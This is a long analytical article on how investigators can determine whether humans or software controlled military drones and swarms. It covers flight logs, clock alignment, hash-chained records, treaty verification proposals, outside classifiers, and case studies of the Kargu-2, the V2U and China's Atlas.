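A thread on ArduPilot's forum, *Arducopter Auto Armed*, shows how much an ordinary user can learn from a log. A quadcopter's owner reported that it had armed and flipped over on the ground without any input from the transmitter or the ground station. Someone replied that the log contained arming and take-off commands, but that the owner had recorded only part of the relevant information. So the drone had started on command, although a program may have sent the command without the owner knowing.

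A US Navy accident left a similar question open. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a harbour in California when the uncrewed boat accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who cited a preliminary investigation and blamed "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy didn't respond when asked whether the command came from a human or a malfunction, and its statement doesn't mention logs.

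The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) nevertheless reported that "a human participant" had sent the command. The Reuters report carried in Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) doesn't identify the sender. It cites an anonymous source who blames both this accident and a collision between two drone boats a few weeks later on a mix of software failures and human error, including poor communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026), an entry created a year after the accident, doesn't identify the sender either. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that the command was inadvertent, but not that an operator sent it.

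### Twelve logs and twelve clocks

Both autopilots count time from the moment they start up, so twelve drones produce twelve logs with different starting points. Some ArduPilot entries, such as those for a camera shutter, record both the time since start-up and GPS time. If drone 7 took a picture after 1,200 seconds and the GPS time corresponds to 14:00:00, it started up at 13:40:00, and the investigator can use that to work out the time of every other entry in its log.

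Clocks also run at slightly different speeds. One that is wrong by 20 parts per million gains or loses 36 milliseconds in half an hour. This hardly matters for a single drone, but drones in a swarm react to one another within fractions of a second. Suppose the merged log shows drone 6 turning at 14:02:30.90 and drone 7 at 14:02:31.00. If each clock may be wrong by a tenth of a second, drone 7 may have turned first, in which case it can't have been following drone 6.

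The messages between the drones can narrow this down, because no message arrives before its sender has sent it. Let d be the amount by which drone 7's clock is ahead of drone 6's. Drone 6 sends a message at 100.00 seconds on its own clock, and drone 7 receives it at 100.25 on its clock. Drone 7 sends another at 101.00 on its clock, and drone 6 receives that one at 100.85. The first message gives d ≤ 100.25 − 100.00, and the second gives d ≥ 101.00 − 100.85, so

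0.15 ≤ d ≤ 0.25 seconds

The investigator can then correct drone 7's times by 0.20 seconds, with an error of at most 0.05 seconds at that point in the flight. More messages usually narrow the range and show whether the clocks drift apart.

This requires each drone to log the messages it sends and receives. If twelve drones each report their position ten times a second and each records the other eleven's reports, half an hour produces about 2.4 million entries for received positions alone. A clock may also jump during the flight. MAVLink lets a component with a less reliable clock adopt a more recent time from another system. One clock wrongly set ahead could therefore affect others, and the investigator would have to find the jump before merging the logs.

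A distributed swarm still needs a merged log. In the Lieber Institute article on Spider's Web, Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, argues that when an operation succeeds because enough drones reach their targets, the record has to capture the behaviour of the group as well as the sequence of individual human decisions.

### Gaps and destroyed drones

The absence of a command from a log is evidence that none arrived only if the drone was recording commands at that moment. PX4 marks any gap in the log with its length in milliseconds. ArduPilot's *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner* describes a counter of missed entries, a setting that turns off whole types of entry and a switch that pauses the continuous sensor data. An investigator should check all of these before treating the absence of a command as evidence.

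The beginning of the log may be incomplete too. By default, PX4 starts recording when the drone arms, according to MathWorks' *Log Simulink Signals Using PX4 ULog*. If someone loads a standing instruction before arming, the log may not show when it arrived or who sent it.

The end of the log is even more likely to be missing. An attack drone destroys its memory card along with itself, or leaves it where the enemy may find it. If a crash cuts the log off mid-entry, software that reads PX4 logs discards the unfinished entry, which may be the one the investigator wanted.

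PX4 can send its log to the ground during the flight, but this requires a good radio link. Some military radios, like the one Rebolo and colleagues tested, are very slow, and jamming may cut the link altogether. The surviving drones' logs may contain the positions that drone 7 reported and the message in which it took on object 31. But they won't contain an order sent straight from the ground station to drone 7, or the calculations on drone 7's mission computer.

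### Sealing the log with a hash chain

Whoever holds the log may also have a reason to change it. If drone 7 damages a farmer's lorry, the operator and the software firm may each want to blame the other. The published ULog format includes no check that would reveal a careful edit.

A hash function such as SHA-256, which MAVLink uses for its signatures, can supply one. In a hash chain, the function's output for each record, called its hash, also depends on the hash before it:

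h_i = H(h_(i-1) ‖ record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the new log entry, h_(i-1) is the previous hash, and ‖ joins the two end to end. The chain begins with an agreed value, h_0.

The effect can be worked out by hand in a toy version where each record is a number and the starting hash is zero. Each new hash is 31 times the previous hash plus the record, keeping only the last three digits. The records come from the first log of drone 7's turn. Someone then changes the sender from 255, the ground station, to 7, the drone itself.

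| Record | Original value | Original hash | Altered value | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission step | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| New flight mode | 4 | 376 | 4 | 376 |
| Sender of the command | 255 | 911 | 7 | 663 |
| Desired bank | 25 | 266 | 25 | 578 |

The last record's hash has changed even though the record itself hasn't, because the hash depends on the altered record. If the forger changes only the sender and leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates the chain gets 663 where the log has 911. With the toy function, a forger can easily find a different record with the same hash, since there are only a thousand possible results. SHA-256 has 2^256, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a record.

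The forger can get round this by replacing the hashes as well. The function is public, so anyone can calculate 663 and 578 and put them in the log to make it consistent again. Only someone who already has the original final hash, 266, can tell that the log has changed, so the latest hash has to go to someone who doesn't control the log, such as the customer, another firm or a regulator. They can then use it to check every earlier record in the chain, even if they never had a copy of the records.

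Records made after the last lodged hash are unprotected, so a forger could delete them without breaking the chain. If the drone sends a hash every ten seconds, at most the last ten seconds of records are exposed. A SHA-256 hash is 256 bits long, so even the slow military radio could carry one in less than a tenth of a second. Neighbouring drones could store the hashes during jamming, but a hash is useless if the log is destroyed and no copy survives.

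A hash chain protects a record from later changes, but the record may already be false when the drone or ground station makes it. For example, if a script gives the wrong sender, the chain preserves that error.

### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

A proposal for a treaty on autonomous weapons uses hashes in a similar way. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on such weapons. The treaty they have in mind would ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves but allow remotely controlled ones. The difficulty is that switching between the two could be as simple as changing a software setting, and inspectors can't realistically prove that no such setting exists. Gubrud and Altmann therefore suggest checking afterwards whether a human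 controlled a particular attack:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands it received and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes could be held in physical keys without which the weapon won't work.
2. A device called a "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a hash of this record and the time of the command to attack. The state keeps the record itself.
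3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the hashes and times.
5. If a suspicion arises later, the organisation can ask the state for the full record and compare it with the stored hash.

The second box makes it possible to check whether the console issued its command before the weapon fired. If the weapon fired first, the command can't have been the cause. But the clock problem applies here too, because a console clock that is half a second ahead could make a command that caused the shot appear to come after it.

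Critics of a ban often objected that states would never let foreigners inspect their weapon software, and that the code might be hard to read or deliberately obscure. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) accepted that a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical to verify, but replied that inspectors could instead verify human control over each use of force. He also suggested that the scheme could include a quota of random checks on the records, so that inspectors wouldn't have to wait for a suspicious incident.

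Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command. A video of someone pressing a button also doesn't show how much they thought about it. To address this, the proposal requires commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's recognition of it. The log can show what was on the screen, but not whether the commander relied on a label that the software had put there.

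They also claim that a leak of the organisation's database would reveal only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but the database would also contain the time of every attack command, which could be valuable to an enemy.

The scheme suits a weapon that survives and stays in contact with its operator. On a one-way attack drone, the second glass box is destroyed with the drone, and its data are lost unless it transmits them first. Jamming may keep the console's message from reaching the weapon, even when the operator approved the attack and it goes ahead. The weapon's record would then look the same as the record of an attack without human control. A state could also use an unregistered drone with no glass box, and inspectors would learn of it only from other evidence.

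For a swarm with a kill box, a complete record might still fail the treaty's test. It would show that the operator drew the box at 13:30 and that a drone attacked at 14:02, with no human selecting the target in between. The log would then be strong evidence that the software chose the target.

### Why the network chose the lorry

The second log of drone 7's turn records a score of 0.83 for how unusual the lorry was. If a neural network produced that score, it calculated it from the camera image using a large number of weights learned in training. An engineer with the image and the exact version of the network can rerun it to confirm the score. The engineer can also paint out parts of the image. If the score falls to 0.40 without the lorry's tarpaulin, the tarpaulin mattered, but the engineer still doesn't know why, or whether it would matter on another lorry.

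Oktenli is more hopeful about what a good record can contain. His list in the Lieber Institute article includes whether the sensors agreed, the probability the system attached to its finding, the elements behind that finding and whether the finding fluctuated before settling. Most of these are straightforward to log. The elements behind a finding are easy to list if the program follows written rules, but for a neural network another program usually has to estimate them, and the estimate may be wrong. A language model can generate an explanation of why it sent the drone, but the explanation may not match the process that led to the order.

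### When the sensor data are false

Oktenli's main warning is that a tamper-evident record can be complete and consistent while the sensor data in it are false. He describes an adversary who gradually distorts a swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks. The drones' records agree with one another, and the probabilities look orderly, because all the drones are working from the same false picture. He therefore treats the integrity of the inputs as a separate obligation from the consistency of the records. He reports no case of this happening to a swarm, but he considers it plausible in Ukraine, where both sides have spent months learning to deceive each other's sensors.

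False GPS signals can have a similar effect within a single flight. In the simulations by Yao and colleagues, the attacker made one drone crash by giving another a false position, without sending the swarm any commands or altering messages between the drones. The crashed drone's log would therefore contain genuine messages from its neighbour and a correct calculation based on them. The investigator would have to check the log of the neighbour, which hadn't crashed and whose reported positions might be wrong by only a few metres.

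Jamming is easier to find than a false GPS signal, because it tends to leave missing or poor GPS readings. Yao and colleagues mention a drone show in Hong Kong at which 46 drones crashed because of GPS jamming. A false signal leaves readings that look normal. ArduPilot can log a false-signal warning from one make of navigation sensor, but an entry without a warning means only that the sensor didn't detect a false signal.

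Comparing the GPS position with other data may expose the error. For example, drone 6's camera might show a row of trees that should have been ten metres further east. Without such a comparison, twelve intact and properly sealed logs could show that drone 7 turned to stay close to drone 6 and that drone 6 was correcting its course by GPS, but not whether the GPS position was correct.

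## Motion and radio signals: judging control from outside

An enemy, a treaty inspector or a journalist usually can't read a drone's logs, and neither can the developer if the drone destroyed itself and its logs. They have to judge from how the drones moved and what radio signals they exchanged. Scientific American's *What Is a Drone, Anyway?* notes that someone who sees an uncrewed aircraft manoeuvring, with no pilot nearby, may be unable to tell whether it is autonomous or remotely piloted.

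Researchers have trained programs that do better than an onlooker, but mostly at related tasks, such as recognising a pilot or a type of aircraft.

### Recognising a pilot

Pilots handle the sticks differently. In *Drone Pilot Identification by Classifying Radio-Control Signals*, Shoufan, Al-Angari and colleagues (2018) tested whether a program could tell them apart. Twenty trained pilots flew a research drone along three trajectories while the team recorded the control signals for pitch, roll, yaw and thrust. The team trained several classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, on simple features of how these signals changed over time. The best one named the right pilot about 90% of the time, compared with about 5% for random guessing. Accuracy depended on the trajectory.

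All twenty pilots were human, and a classifier that can only choose among them will pick one even when software is flying. It also needs earlier flights by the same pilots and readable control signals, which an encrypted link would hide from an outsider. A developer could have both for its own operators. Shoufan and colleagues suggest checking the pilot's identity continuously to detect a hijacking, which seems a more realistic use than identifying an enemy.

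A later scheme, *DP-GAN*, uses the commands the drone received and the way the drone tilted. It reached 94.42% accuracy in natural conditions and 97.02% in constrained ones. *Identifying drone operator by deep learning and ensemble learning* describes an approach that combines four radio-control signals with fifteen from motion sensors. Much of this information comes from inside the system, so these methods suit a developer better than an outsider.

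*DP-GAN* also includes a program that generates realistic flight data for training. An armed force could presumably use a similar program to make automatic flight look manual.

### Manual and automatic flight

A quadcopter on autopilot tends to fly straight from one point to the next, while a person tends to fly it along more curved paths. The difference is much smaller for fixed-wing aircraft, probably because they have to turn in wide arcs anyway.

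*Race Against the Machine* (2023), a dataset of fast indoor flights, includes flights by a human pilot and by control programs. The human flights vary more, while the programs sent corrections 160 or 275 times a second. But the flights also differ in ways unrelated to control. The pilot flew for 84 to 108 seconds and tried to fit in as many laps as possible, while the programs flew two or three laps in about 25 or 45 seconds. The pilot's camera was tilted at 30 degrees and the programs' at 40 or 50. A classifier trained on the videos might therefore score well by recognising the camera angle, which would be useless on a battlefield.

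Most recent work on flight paths doesn't try to identify the controller. *Object Identification Under Known Dynamics* (2025) reports 96% accuracy at telling types of aircraft apart in a test on 300 new trajectories, though the program sometimes rated a quadcopter only slightly likelier than a helicopter, at about 51% to 49%. Yun, Anderson and Fioranelli (2023), in *Estimation of drone intention using trajectory frequency*, used simulated radar tracks to estimate whether a drone was taking pictures, smuggling or making a kamikaze attack. A fast approach towards a building suggests an attack, but it can't be used to tell a pilot from a guidance program, because both would approach fast.

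A group led by Gera Weiss at Ben-Gurion University tried to work out where a drone's pilot is standing. HSToday reported in 2020 that the method relies on visible differences in how the drone behaves depending on where the pilot is. For example, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Attention Rogue Drone Pilots*, a pilot finds it harder to see a distant drone move along the line of sight than across it. The group tested its program in a simulator. The method assumes a pilot exists, and this clue would be of little use if the pilot were watching through the drone's camera.

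The shortage of labelled training data is another obstacle. *3D UAV Trajectory Estimation and Classification from Internet Videos via Language Model* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes accurately labelled flight paths as prohibitively expensive and extracts paths from online videos instead. Its program labels each video with the drone's path and type. A classifier for control would also need labels showing whether a person or software was in control, which a video of an attack rarely provides. The armed force that flew the drone may have recorded this, but it has little reason to share its records.

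### Finding the leader of a flock

In some swarms, one drone has the route and the others follow their neighbours. An observer who found that drone would know where directions enter the swarm.

Zheng, Panerati and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Approach to Private Flocking in Mobile Robot Teams*, simulated nine quadcopters, one of which was the leader. They trained a neural network to identify the leader from the positions of all nine, sampled about twice a second for five seconds. It was correct in 86.9% of test cases, compared with 11% for random guessing.

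The team then tried to hide the leader. Over fifty rounds, a search program adjusted fifteen settings, such as how strongly the drones kept together. It favoured flocks that flew well and hid their leader from the network, which kept training on the new flights. Some flocks did both, although they tended to be slightly slower and less smooth. Leaders were harder to hide on straight routes.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their observer was unrealistically powerful because it knew every drone's exact position. Random position errors of about one metre reduced its accuracy only slightly, and errors of about two metres reduced it further. An observer in combat might also lose sight of some drones. *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies* (2025) uses a robot that interacts with the swarm instead of only watching it. Doing that in combat would mean sending a drone into the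 enemy's formation.

Correctly identifying the leader doesn't reveal whether a pilot is controlling it or it is following a route that someone loaded the day before. A network trained to choose one of nine drones as the leader would also choose one if the swarm had no leader.

### Kallenborn's three indicators

All these classifiers need examples of the behaviour they are meant to recognise. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, suggests signs that an observer could look for without such examples. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), he asks how to check compliance with limits on autonomous weapons and proposes examining how states actually use their drones. Three signs may indicate autonomy: reactions faster than a human's, numbers too large for people to pilot individually, and behaviour that adapts to events. He treats these as clues to combine with other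 evidence, such as wreckage.

Reaction speed is one clue to whether a person or software is steering a drone. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a simple visual signal, and longer to choose between several responses. The video and radio links add further delay. If a net springs up in front of a drone and it swerves a twentieth of a second later, software almost certainly made it swerve.

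But that software may only avoid obstacles while an operator flies the drone and picks its targets. A fast reaction is good evidence only about the function that reacted. The observer also has to know what the drone reacted to, and when. A radar that updates once a second can't measure a delay of a twentieth of a second, and an operator who saw the net being prepared could have ordered the swerve in advance.

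### How many drones one person can fly

Researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a measure called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich. In terms of drones, the formula is

drones per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If these are 50 seconds and 10 seconds, one operator can handle 50 / 10 + 1 = 6 drones. After dealing with one drone, the operator has 50 seconds to deal with five others before the first needs attention again.

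Measured values of fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, vary widely with the task and with how much the robots can do alone. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier tests with simulated robots in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites a range of eight to twelve.

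*FleetScape* (2026) tested fleets of five, ten and fifteen drones on inspection flights. Each drone needed a pilot's attention about every 263 seconds, and a manual takeover took about 38 seconds. If every intervention took that long, one pilot could look after about seven drones.

If an observer sees twelve drones dodging and attacking independently, knows that they have one operator, and has good reason to think one operator can control at most six at once, then the operator can't have been piloting them all individually. But an outsider usually doesn't know how many operators there are. Even a very large attack may have one pilot per drone, as Operation Spider's Web reportedly did.

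A large number of drones also doesn't rule out pre-programmed routes, as Kallenborn notes. A drone that follows a stored route for half an hour has a neglect time of 1,800 seconds. If loading the route takes 10 seconds, the formula gives 181 drones per operator, even though none of them makes its own decisions.

They also do not rule out a human giving general orders to the whole group. If each 10-second order goes to a group of twelve drones, the operator in the first example can direct six groups, or 72 drones. *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control* (Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated contest in which players draw on a touchscreen to show where their swarm should gather and what it should avoid. One drawing worked for 6, 12 or 24 simulated vehicles, each of which calculated its own movements. A captured vehicle immediately began to follow its new owner's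 latest drawing, even if the owner had made it before the capture. An observer who counted 24 vehicles could correctly conclude that nobody was steering each of them, even though a human was directing the group.

### Ten drones near Bordeaux

A drone that responds to something unexpected isn't just following a fixed route, but this doesn't show that an operator ordered the response. Software can respond without a new order, and the resulting movement may look the same from outside.

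*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) reports outdoor flights of ten small quadcopters near Bordeaux on 9 and 10 April 2025. The swarm had no leader. Each drone had its own control program, which took account of only the two neighbours that influenced it most. The program turned the drone to match their direction (alignment) and to stay near them (attraction). Other rules handled navigation and avoiding an intruder.

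The team then sent another drone towards the middle of the swarm. In one run, the ten drones turned together as it approached from the front. Their formation briefly broke up, but within five or six seconds they were flying in the same direction again. In another run, they split into a higher and a lower group and came back together about five seconds after the intruder left. Engineers had written the rule for avoiding an intruder, but nobody had ordered these particular manoeuvres. To someone on the ground, they might have looked like the result of a commander ordering the swarm to scatter and regroup.

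In a separate test, a timer switched the alignment setting between low and high every 60 seconds. The loosely grouped drones lined up in about 5 seconds when the setting rose and took about 15 seconds to loosen up again when it fell. An observer might have attributed the sudden change to a live order.

This swarm would also have failed the speed test, even though software was flying it, because it reacted no faster than a human pilot could have. The control programs sent new positions only twice a second, and in the team's model, a drone took about 1.1 seconds to cover 63% of the distance to a new position.

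The experiments show that a few local rules are enough to produce such behaviour in real aircraft, but they can't show how often it occurs in other swarms. They were small, and wind and radio delays made some of the measurements noisy.

The table applies the three indicators to four kinds of control. The last two correspond to Swarmer's marked-target and kill-box missions.

| Kind of control | Faster than a person | Too many to pilot individually | Adapts to events |
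|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot per drone | Only in automatic functions such as obstacle avoidance | No, but an observer may not know how many pilots there are | Yes |
| Pre-programmed routes | Only in automatic functions | Possible | Little or not at all |
| Operator marks the targets, software flies the attack | Possible | Possible | Yes |
| Software selects the targets inside a kill box | Possible | Possible | Yes |

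The indicators can help rule out individual piloting or a fixed route. But they are the same in the last two rows, and the difference between those two types of control is what a treaty on autonomous weapons would regulate.

### What a radio link shows

Radio signals reveal things that motion doesn't. *Drone Remote Identification Based on Zadoff-Chu Sequences and Time-Frequency Images* (2025) notes that receivers can pick up these signals in the dark and without a direct view of the drone. Several receivers together can also locate a transmitter on the ground.

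Encryption hides a message's content but not its timing or length. *Machine Learning-Based Delay-Aware UAV Detection and Operation Mode Identification* (2019) describes a system that uses encrypted Wi-Fi traffic to detect a drone and work out whether it is on standby, hovering or flying forward.

Classifying drones by their radio signals gets harder as the categories become more specific. Medaiyese, Syed and Lauf (2020), in *Machine Learning Framework for RF-Based Drone Detection and Identification System*, trained three classifiers on signals between drones and their controllers. Average accuracy was 99.96% for detecting a drone, 90.73% for identifying its type and 70.09% for identifying its operating mode. None of the three was designed to determine whether a person or a program was sending the commands.

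If a receiver picks up a short transmission from the ground station just before drone 7 turns towards the lorry, and before each of its other turns, the ground station is probably directing the drone. But the commands could come from a planning program there rather than from the operator. Near Bordeaux, the drones' control programs sent their instructions through the drone-show company's ground control centre, because the company's flight system required it. A receiver would have detected a steady stream of commands from the ground, even though the swarm was following its own rules.

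Radio messages between drones are just as easy to misread. If drone 6 sends a message just before drone 7 turns, it may be a routine position report, an instruction from a leader, or an operator's order that drone 6 is relaying. If the messages are encrypted, an outsider may be unable to tell which it is.

Radio silence is even more ambiguous, because it is compatible with very close human control and with none at all. Yun and colleagues note that radio-based methods don't work well on highly autonomous drones that don't communicate with a ground station. Drones on a stored route, like the scouts that Pasika can send out, may also be silent. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable may be silent too, even if its pilot steers it all the way to the target. The observer may also miss a signal because they are too far away or listening on the wrong frequency.

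A defender can learn more by jamming the drones' radio link. If they still attack, they didn't need a live command to finish the mission. But the jamming may have caused the software to take over from the operator, so the test can't show who controlled the swarm before the jamming started.

### When an accurate classifier misleads

In a hypothetical example, researchers have overcome all these difficulties and built a classifier that can tell from outside whether a human or software selected a target. It is right 90% of the time in both cases. Investigators use it on 1,000 drone attacks, and software selected the target in only 20 of them.

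The classifier correctly flags 18 of those 20. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 attacks. Of the 116 attacks it flags, software selected the target in just 18. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged attack was really one of these is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 15.5%

If only 2% of swarms act on their own, a classifier that is 90% accurate is wrong about five times out of six when it flags a swarm as autonomous. Answering "human" every time would be right in 98% of cases.

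The same classifier would be much more useful against a unit whose software selects half its targets, because 90% of its flags would then be right. Investigators therefore need a reasonable estimate of how common software selection is before they can interpret a flag, and they don't have one for real swarms. Even the number of swarm missions in Ukraine is in dispute. Two investigators who started from very different estimates could reach opposite conclusions about the same flagged attack.

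## Wreckage and investigations: what outsiders have established

Outsiders can learn more when they recover the drone, which may show them what parts it carried and sometimes what software it was running. But the best-known outside finding about drones attacking without an operator is only a few sentences long. It concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes.

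### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and pushed back the army of Khalifa Haftar, a warlord from the east. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya described the offensive in a report dated 8 March 2021. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints the relevant paragraphs.

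According to the panel, uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" then "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2 as an example of these systems and also mentioned other loitering munitions. A loitering munition circles over an area until it has a target and then crashes into it. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

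The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit any particular convoy, and people fly the larger combat aircraft by remote control. The remark about connectivity describes what the weapons could do. A drone that can attack without a radio link may still have an operator using one.

The two paragraphs refer to an annex about the Kargu-2, but they don't describe a single attack with a place and a victim, or explain how the panel knew how the weapons were programmed. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" probably refers to Pantsir air-defence systems, because it comes straight after a mention of them and the rest of the sentence is about how they were used. James Vincent of The Verge, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, took it to mean Haftar's forces. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the report doesn't say for certain that such weapons killed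 anyone. The UN declined to comment, according to a news story on AI Incident Database.

Kallenborn writes that Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence-industry agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but acknowledged that Turkish drones can carry the technology.

STM, which makes the Kargu-2, has described the drone in ways that fit either autonomous attack or human control. According to an NPR report on KPBS (2021), the Kargu-2 has both an autonomous and a manual mode. STM says onboard machine learning helps the drone attack fixed or moving targets, including vehicles and people. The Independent cites the company's claims that the drone can select and engage targets and that 20 can work together. But STM's promotional videos have shown an operator choosing the target and the drone carrying out only the final dive.

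Experts disagreed about what this meant. Kallenborn told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" that machine learning picked targets in the attack. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to link any casualty to one weapon.

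Even the panel's label is open to dispute. McDonald notes that some people call all loitering munitions lethal autonomous weapons and others don't. Israel's Harpy, a 1980s design, circles for up to nine hours and dives on any air-defence radar it detects. Under a broad definition, both the Harpy and a landmine are autonomous weapons.

McDonald's reading fits the evidence better. The panel's report is reasonable evidence that government forces had the Kargu-2 and used it in the offensive, and that the weapon could attack without a radio link. It doesn't establish that any attack took place without an operator, or that a Kargu-2 killed anyone in such an attack.

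### The V2U and its coloured wings

Investigators know much more about the V2U, a Russian fixed-wing attack drone, because Ukrainians have recovered and dismantled several. Its first known use in combat was in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. On 9 June that year, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, published a description of the drone's parts. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes HUR's main conclusion, that the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence".

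The table draws on Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) and on the Ukrainian news site Espreso.

| Reported part | Likely purpose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson Orin module in a Chinese minicomputer | Recognising things in the camera image | Whether the software picks targets, follows one that a person picked, or only navigates |
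| Camera, and a 128-gigabyte drive for images of the terrain | Finding the way without GPS | Who chose the destination and the target |
| Laser rangefinder pointing down | Measuring height, and perhaps matching the shape of the ground to a map | The same |
| Modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile company | Letting a pilot fly the drone through its camera | Whether a pilot did so on a given flight |

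Of the V2U's parts, the modem is the strongest evidence against calling the drone fully autonomous. HUR lists it by make and model and says that a person can fly the drone with it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from a Washington think tank, says instead that Ukrainian analysis found no communication parts of the kind an operator would need, and concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

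Both descriptions may be right about different aircraft, since Long War Journal shows that the design has changed. But an investigator can't apply the CSIS finding to a V2U without checking whether that aircraft had a modem. If it did, the mobile company's records might show whether the SIM card was connected during the attack and how much data it carried. Live video uses a lot of data, so a card that carried none would be good evidence that nobody was flying the drone over that network.

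The most detailed examination outside HUR comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us. He is independent of HUR but works closely with Ukraine's military, so he is not a neutral source. In May 2025 he estimated that Russia was using 30 to 50 of the drones a day.

That month he also reported an attack by a "swarm of seven" on the village of Velykyi Burluk. He said the drones apparently noticed vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* calls it an attempted strike. The circle suggests coordination, but the claim that the drones chose their own targets is an inference from how they moved. Someone could have given them the location beforehand, or marked the targets over the mobile network.

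According to Long War Journal, if the drones did find the targets themselves, the software may have mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones. It may also have worked as intended, because Ukrainian troops often use civilian vehicles and the Russians may have programmed the drones to attack them.

Some V2Us have wings painted in different colours, which other drones can see through their cameras. Beskrestnov believes the colours help the drones recognise one another and keep formation. The Economist article in The Straits Times describes a different system, in which the colours set the order of attack. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over that target. If it only loses sight of the red drone, it may attack too early and cause the drones behind it to attack out of order too.

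These accounts are compatible, but to confirm either, an examiner would need the program that responds to the colours as well as the paint. In The Economist's version, a drone could switch targets after losing sight of another drone, so a switch wouldn't prove that an operator or a program had reassessed the targets.

The V2U's degree of autonomy may vary between flights. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of a 2026 New York Times investigation, mentions that some V2U tests covered only the "last mile", in which software homes in on a target that a person has already chosen. The recovered parts are strong evidence that the V2U can navigate without GPS and fairly good evidence that it can recognise targets, but they don't show who selected the target in Velykyi Burluk.

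### Claims that rest on one party's word

Outsiders know even less about some well-known swarms. In Gaza in 2021, Israel's forces used drones to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. The Straits Times calls this the first combat drone swarm, but adds that it is unclear how the drones communicated. The gap is serious because drones that don't exchange information aren't a swarm in the sense used here, and several operators with a shared map could have done the same job.

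China's Atlas system has had more publicity, but nobody outside China has verified it, and everything known about it comes from Chinese state media and experts with ties to the state. On 25 March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV showed footage in which Atlas reportedly searched an area with three similar-looking targets, identified the command vehicle and sent drones to hit it. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* also lists claims that each launch vehicle carries 48 drones, one command vehicle can manage up to 96, and one person can control them all.

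Even genuine footage of the strike wouldn't show how Atlas identified the command vehicle. Engineers could have loaded its position before launch, or trained the software on images of that vehicle from every angle. In a convincing test, outsiders would place the vehicles after launch and record every message sent to the drones.

The makers of a Swedish drone have published more detail. In September 2026, several outlets reported a test in which a drone with software from the Swedish firm Scaleout Systems chose a target and dropped an explosive on it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, someone pressed a button to start the system. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and flew to it. The mission took less than 320 seconds and didn't need a radio link,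 though a pilot stood by to take over.

People had also set limits in advance. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human. It is less clear how much the software decided within that map. Tom's Hardware reports that the people running the test had set the parameters "to engage an armored engineering vehicle". If they had named that type of vehicle beforehand, the software found the target itself but followed a standing instruction in ranking it first.

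The main source for the test is Scaleout's own video, so the account still depends on the developer. But it is specific enough that an examiner with access to the drone could check it by rerunning the recorded video through the same version of the software and seeing whether the vehicles were ranked in the same order.

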